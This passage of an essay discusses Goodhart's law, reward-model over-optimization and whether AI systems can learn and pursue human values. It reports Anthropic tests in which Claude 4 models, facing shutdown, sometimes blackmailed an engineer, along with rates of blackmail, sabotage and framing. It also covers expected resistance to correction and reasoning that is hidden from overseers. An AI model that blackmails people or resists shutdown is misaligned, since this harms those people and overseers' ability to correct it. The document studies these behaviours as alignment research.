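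One reply is that considering only two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because a capable planner's first idea may already be the result of a hard search. Another reply uses the example of an AI that values diamonds and runs many diamond factories. An efficiency gain of 0.001% is worth a great deal at that scale, so the AI looks for cheaper processes, some of which add impurities. It then has to decide how impure a diamond can be. Its search for efficiency keeps producing borderline cases of its concept of a diamond, even though it never set out to find flaws in that concept.

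The evidence from planners partly supports Turner. The simulated robot in the maze did better when a learned generator suggested a few plausible movements than when it searched for the best predicted result. But heavy training against a reward model made language models' answers worse, even though the models don't search for high scores when they answer a question. The search had happened during training. Turner's argument may hold for an agent that already cares about roughly the right things, but developers still have to produce such an agent. The example of the brother also has limits, since nobody has seen how a person's care for their family would change if they could plan like a superintelligent machine.

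### Should there be a limit on optimization itself?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers should limit how strongly they optimize general-purpose AI systems. It starts from the premises that developers can't write down exactly what they want, and that training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies even the objective they do write down, because data, computing power and the model's capacity are finite.

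Whether these gaps matter under strong optimization depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme values of the true goal. Nobody can measure this, because nobody can express the true goal mathematically. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers can't find the breaking point in advance. They also expect that a highly capable agent would resist correction once its aims had diverged from its developers', so passing the breaking point could be irreversible. They suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting the model's capacity so that it can't optimize beyond a certain point.

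The argument for caution is stronger than the argument for any particular limit, because nobody can tell how much margin a limit leaves without knowing where more optimization becomes harmful. Maier and colleagues consider harmful over-optimization a plausible default, but in some mathematical cases more optimization keeps helping, and the true reward never fell in about four-fifths of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues. A limit set too low would give up real benefits, although a limited agent can sometimes make good use of an objective that would be dangerous in a stronger one. A limit on training also wouldn't stop people from using the finished model to search through millions of plans.

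Methods that keep a system close to familiar behaviour also make it less likely to produce something unfamiliar when people want it. Suppose a quantilizer draws on the ideas medical researchers ordinarily have, and one in a billion of those ideas would cure a certain disease. Even if the score ranks the cure first, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will pick it only about once in ten million tries. To pick it reliably, q would have to be about one in a billion, and the guarantee would then allow expected harm up to a billion times that of the base distribution. Developers could switch to a base distribution in which cures are more common, such as the ideas of a highly capable AI, but they would then need to know that this AI's ordinary ideas were safe.

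## Is the difference about tolerating errors or about difficulty in learning?

A chatbot's common sense and a heavily optimized reward model differ both in what they model and in how they are used. The chatbot's common sense models facts, while the reward model models what people value. People consult the chatbot, whereas a training process searches for whatever the reward model scores highest. To find out which difference matters, we need to change one at a time.

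| | Consulted | Optimized |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Some commercial language models answer over 90% of everyday questions correctly across more than 100 languages. | In the robot maze, a long search nearly doubled the gap between the world model's predictions and what happened. |
| Values | Language models predict everyday social norms better than nearly all individual people do. | As training pushed summaries towards higher reward-model scores, people eventually liked them less. |

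The social norms result comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), which compared the average size of the models' errors with each person's on the same scenarios. A model can predict norms better than most people because a norm is what people in general think, and one person's opinion is only a rough guide to that. Individual choices are harder to predict. Wang and colleagues' two matched reward models were wrong on about a fifth of held-out comparisons.

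In the table, changing the model's role makes results worse for both facts and values, while changing the subject makes little difference as long as people only consult the model. However, the four cases use different measures, and other cases would look better. For example, MuZero planned very well with a learned model, and light optimization improved the summaries.

Experiments that put the same model in both roles are better evidence, because the subject stays the same and only the role changes. The maze world model was useful for comparing recorded movements but no better than chance with plans from long searches. When Wang and colleagues optimized against their reward models, much of the gain in score had no matching gain in gold reward.

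It isn't surprising that the two subjects look alike when people only consult the model, because what people value is a fact about people. A robot that says its owner would mind losing the plates is making a factual prediction.

### What Shah and Wentworth disagreed about

Rohin Shah suggested a similar explanation in his 2019 exchange with John Wentworth. Shah expected machines to become superhuman at understanding images, although nobody could write down the right measure of how similar two images are. He asked why values were different, and guessed Wentworth would say the difference was optimization, since nobody was optimizing hard against what image models had learned.

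Wentworth said his reason was different. A machine can predict the hidden part of a picture very well and still group things differently from people, and he wanted a way to check that its groupings matched theirs. He compared this to designing the world's largest bridge. Records of millions of earlier bridges might suggest that a scaled-up standard design will stand, but an engineer would still want to simulate the new bridge before building it.

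Wentworth expected more trouble with values than with trees, partly because people disagree more about values. Values also depend on how people would judge situations that never arise. And a machine needs something like the concept of a tree to predict the world, but he thought it could predict the world well without treating anything in it as an agent with wants.

That last argument looks weaker now. Language models learn by predicting what people write, and predicting a complaint about missing plates would be hard without some grasp of what the writer wanted. The argument about situations that never arise still seems right, because people have written little about them.

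Shah wasn't sure, but he thought optimization was reasonably likely to go badly if developers froze a machine's idea of human values and then made the machine much more capable. He expected a real system to keep learning, however. He also pointed out that Wentworth's values presumably differed from his own, and that he wouldn't obviously face disaster if Wentworth became more capable.

Both explanations can be true. The kitchen robot's mistaken preference for bare kitchens does no harm until a search finds one, and the search is harmless if the robot and its owner agree about every kitchen it can reach. Optimization explains how the mistake causes damage, but Wentworth was more concerned with why the machine would make it and why nobody would notice it beforehand.

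### A stricter standard is harder to learn

Wentworth later drew on the 2ε bound to argue that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. One of his examples is the story of Soviet nail factories that were rewarded for the number of nails they made, so they made lots of tiny, useless ones. The count was a fair measure of useful output while the factories made ordinary nails, but it stopped being even roughly right once they switched to tiny ones.

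Wentworth was criticizing the early-stopping rule from Karwowski and colleagues, which relies on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. One of the researchers replied that the angle gives every situation equal weight. Two rewards can therefore look almost identical in the situations people usually see and still be far apart by this measure.

If Wentworth is right, we can't fully separate tolerance of errors from difficulty in learning. A strong search requires low error across all the options it searches, so a system has to learn what people want even in situations unlike its training data. Learning values well enough to maximize them may therefore be very hard, even if learning them well enough to answer questions is easy.

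A rough calculation shows how expensive it could be to check that a system has met the stricter standard. For a robot that draws 10,000 plans, the share of terrible, overrated plans must be about one in a million to keep the chance of disaster at 1%. Its makers could check plans at random. To be 95% confident that the share is that low, they would have to check about three million plans without finding a terrible one, because

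(1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000 ≈ 5%

If each check took a person one minute, this would be about 25 years of full-time work. A search ten times as large would require ten times as many checks.

The calculation is the same for a world model whose false predictions make one plan in a million look wonderful. But a machine can often test factual predictions by itself, while checks on values need people, or a second machine that people trust to judge as they would. An equally strict standard may therefore be much harder to meet for values, especially since extra preference data bring improvement so slowly.

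Random checking is also inefficient. People can look for flaws deliberately, as researchers did with Go programs, and find far more of them for the same effort. But it's then harder to estimate how many are left.

### When behaviour fits more than one set of values

More data will help only if it can distinguish the right values from the wrong ones. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't always do this, because people don't always act in their own interests. To infer people's values from their behaviour, an observer has to assume something about how well their behaviour serves those values.

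Let R be the reward a person is after, and let p be the person's planner, which turns a reward into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Now imagine a planner q that always does what p would do if the reward were reversed, so that q(R) = p(−R). Then

q(−R) = p(R)

Someone with planner q who wants exactly the opposite will behave in the same way in every situation.

For example, a robot's owner leaves the dishes overnight and washes them at breakfast. The owner may value a quiet evening and be good at arranging one, or may want a clean kitchen at bedtime but be too tired. The owner could also love dirty dishes and be very bad at getting what they want. Watching the owner couldn't rule out this last explanation, though we would dismiss it at once.

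Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, isn't enough to work out what people want from their behaviour. One very simple theory is that people want to do exactly what they do and always succeed. Stating this theory takes hardly any more information than describing the behaviour itself, and a realistic account of human wants and weaknesses is likely to take more.

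Many factual theories can fit the same observations too. But if two theories make different predictions about a dishwasher, someone can test them by running it. Two theories about what the owner wants may agree on everything the owner will ever do. People get around this by assuming that others think roughly as they do. A machine could learn the same assumptions from human writing, but it couldn't confirm them from behaviour.

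This ambiguity doesn't matter if the robot only has to predict when the owner will wash up, because every theory gives the same answer. It matters once the robot maximizes the reward in one of the theories. So how the robot uses the theory still determines how much harm follows, but more observations of the same kind wouldn't shrink the ambiguity as they would a small inaccuracy.

A related problem occurs in real training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then gave them the usual fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which specification their documents had discussed, so the examples alone didn't determine what the models learned from them. This is also encouraging, because developers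 can use such documents to supply some of what the examples leave open.

### When people disagree

Sometimes people don't share a single set of values for a model to learn. Suppose 60% of a town's residents prefer a bare worktop and 40% prefer to keep their utensils within reach. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score the bare worktop about 0.4 points higher, which correctly predicts a 60% chance that a randomly chosen resident will prefer it. But a robot that maximizes this score will clear every worktop in town, including those of the 40% who want their utensils within reach.

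The reward model had no error here, so the result doesn't depend on how much error an optimizer can tolerate. In this case the robot could learn each household's taste. But when one decision affects everyone, someone has to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them before we can measure how far an objective is from human values.

Alignment researchers also disagree about what "human values" means. Some use the phrase for what people say when asked. Others mean what people would want if they knew much more and had thought about it for a very long time. Language models have plenty of data on what people say, but nobody has data on what people would conclude after such long reflection. Experts also dispute facts, but they usually agree that there is an answer and roughly what would count as evidence for it.

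### Knowing what people value without pursuing it

GPT-4 was already giving sensible answers to everyday moral questions when Matthew Barnett wrote *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that researchers at MIRI should therefore consider alignment somewhat easier than they had before. Two of them, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had used stories to illustrate the difficulty of specifying values. In Yudkowsky's story, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a dangerous building, and a wish-granting machine throws her out of it. In the one Soares used, Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to make mistakes like these.

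Barnett accepted that MIRI's researchers had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and had thought it would be hard to make an AI care about them. But he argued that they had also expected difficulty with a problem between these two, getting an explicit judgment of how good any outcome is. He thought language models were close to providing this, and that developers would soon be able to show a model an outcome, ask whether it was good, and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

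Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting human values into an AI's preferences, and that predicting them isn't enough. The complexity of values matters because developers would have to get a lot of detail into those preferences by an unreliable process.

One participant in the discussion reduced Barnett's idea to a short piece of code that asks GPT what is good. Another replied that code to phone a random number and ask whoever answers would also be short, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment.

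Others doubted that there is a clear line between predicting human preferences and pursuing them. GPT-4 is useful because the text it predicts is often the help someone asked for. One commenter asked what evidence could show that a model predicts human preferences without having any preferences of its own. Another thought current models do care about people's preferences, but asked whether this would last under much stronger optimization.

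Barnett suggested that, in theory, developers could connect a model's judgments to a general-purpose maximizer. They would then be optimizing against those judgments instead of just consulting them. An ordinary person's judgment may be good enough for ordinary questions, but a maximizer would look for outcomes that the model wrongly approves of. GPT-4's answers were therefore strong evidence that machines can learn values well enough to be consulted, but much weaker evidence that anyone could safely maximize the values they had learned.

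Judgments like these can still prevent some mistakes. The kitchen robot knew that people mind losing their plates but didn't use that knowledge when it chose a plan. If a language model had checked the plan before the robot acted, it would probably have rejected it. A harder search could still find plans that both the reward model and the language model wrongly rate as good, but such plans should be rarer.

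Researchers can test whether a model's choices match its moral judgments. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presents a language model with a dilemma and asks whether it would be right to report what happened, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. A model might know what is right and what people usually do, but choose something else. However, the test measures only what the model says, and a model may behave differently when it can act.

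### How far alignment training carries over

Anthropic has tested how its Claude models act in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model discovers that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. In one example, the model wrote that this could be considered blackmail and then decided to do it anyway.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think the main cause was a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in harmless behaviour had used ordinary conversations, but in these dilemmas the model was acting on its own with software tools. They believe it fell back on expectations from its earliest training, which included a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AIs. They don't think the training rewards caused the bad behaviour, because further reinforcement learning made the models behave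 better.

If they are right, the blackmail happened because the model's learned good behavior in conversation didn't fully carry over to a different kind of situation, not because a search found an overrated option. In that case, learned values can fail even without strong optimization against a flawed score.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

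| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these dilemmas with reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

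The advice resembled the test least, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. It worked as well as about 28 times as much text about dilemmas like the test's, and also improved behaviour on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of its principles, the rate was 19%.

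Training a model on close copies of a test can hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate on the test fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

A reward model also did badly on unfamiliar material here. The researchers used one from Anthropic's usual training to choose which examples of good behaviour to keep, and this worked even worse than simply keeping the examples in which the AI had behaved well. They think the reward model judged behaviour poorly in this kind of situation.

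In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without this training, although the stories weren't written with blackmail in mind. Across several models, those that remembered the principles better also tended to behave better, so knowing the principles and pursuing them were at least related. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

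Fixes for other known failures have also carried over to new tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to raise scores on public safety tests, which are proxies for good behaviour. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't optimized for, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Optimizing these proxies produced real improvements, but only for problems researchers already knew how to measure.

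Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations, and they don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed reward. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, gives a less hopeful assessment. According to Lindsey, alignment training often generalizes poorly, and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May experiments, in which some kinds of training also carried over badly.

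Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If developers can't read why a model behaved well, they will find it harder to predict whether it will behave well in a new situation. Checking that a machine's values match ours, as Wentworth wanted, may therefore be getting harder even as those values improve.

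### What each view predicts

If tolerance of errors is the main difference, a fixed objective should become more dangerous as the system optimizing it gets stronger. World models should cause similar problems under equally intensive search, and limiting the search should prevent most of the harm in both cases.

If generalization is the main difficulty, improvement should depend on how well models handle situations unlike their training data. More capable models might then be safer, because they could learn concepts closer to ours, as Shah expected for trees. Explaining reasons to a model should keep working better than only showing it examples. Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements. But Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how the methods will work as models grow.

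If behaviour doesn't determine values, two very capable models could learn from the same choices and give the same answers in every familiar case, yet pursue different outcomes in a new one. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this, though training on explicit principles might. Greater capability wouldn't settle disagreements between people either. A better model would predict the town's 60–40 split more precisely, but its makers would still have to decide what the robot should do with the worktops.

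If the main problem is getting machines to pursue the values they know, models should approach perfect scores on moral questions but still sometimes misbehave when they act. Good behaviour in today's models would then give limited reassurance about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. Hubinger would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection over what a typical person would want, but is still very worried about future models.

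Researchers could test some of these predictions by giving a planner a world model and a reward model, then introducing errors of the same size into one model at a time. If the planner's choices got worse at the same rate in both cases as it searched harder, the model's role would explain most of the difference. If they got worse faster with the faulty reward model, what the model is about would matter too. The errors would also have to be equally large in the unusual situations that a hard search reaches, and measuring the reward model's errors there requires people to say what they want in situations they have never faced.
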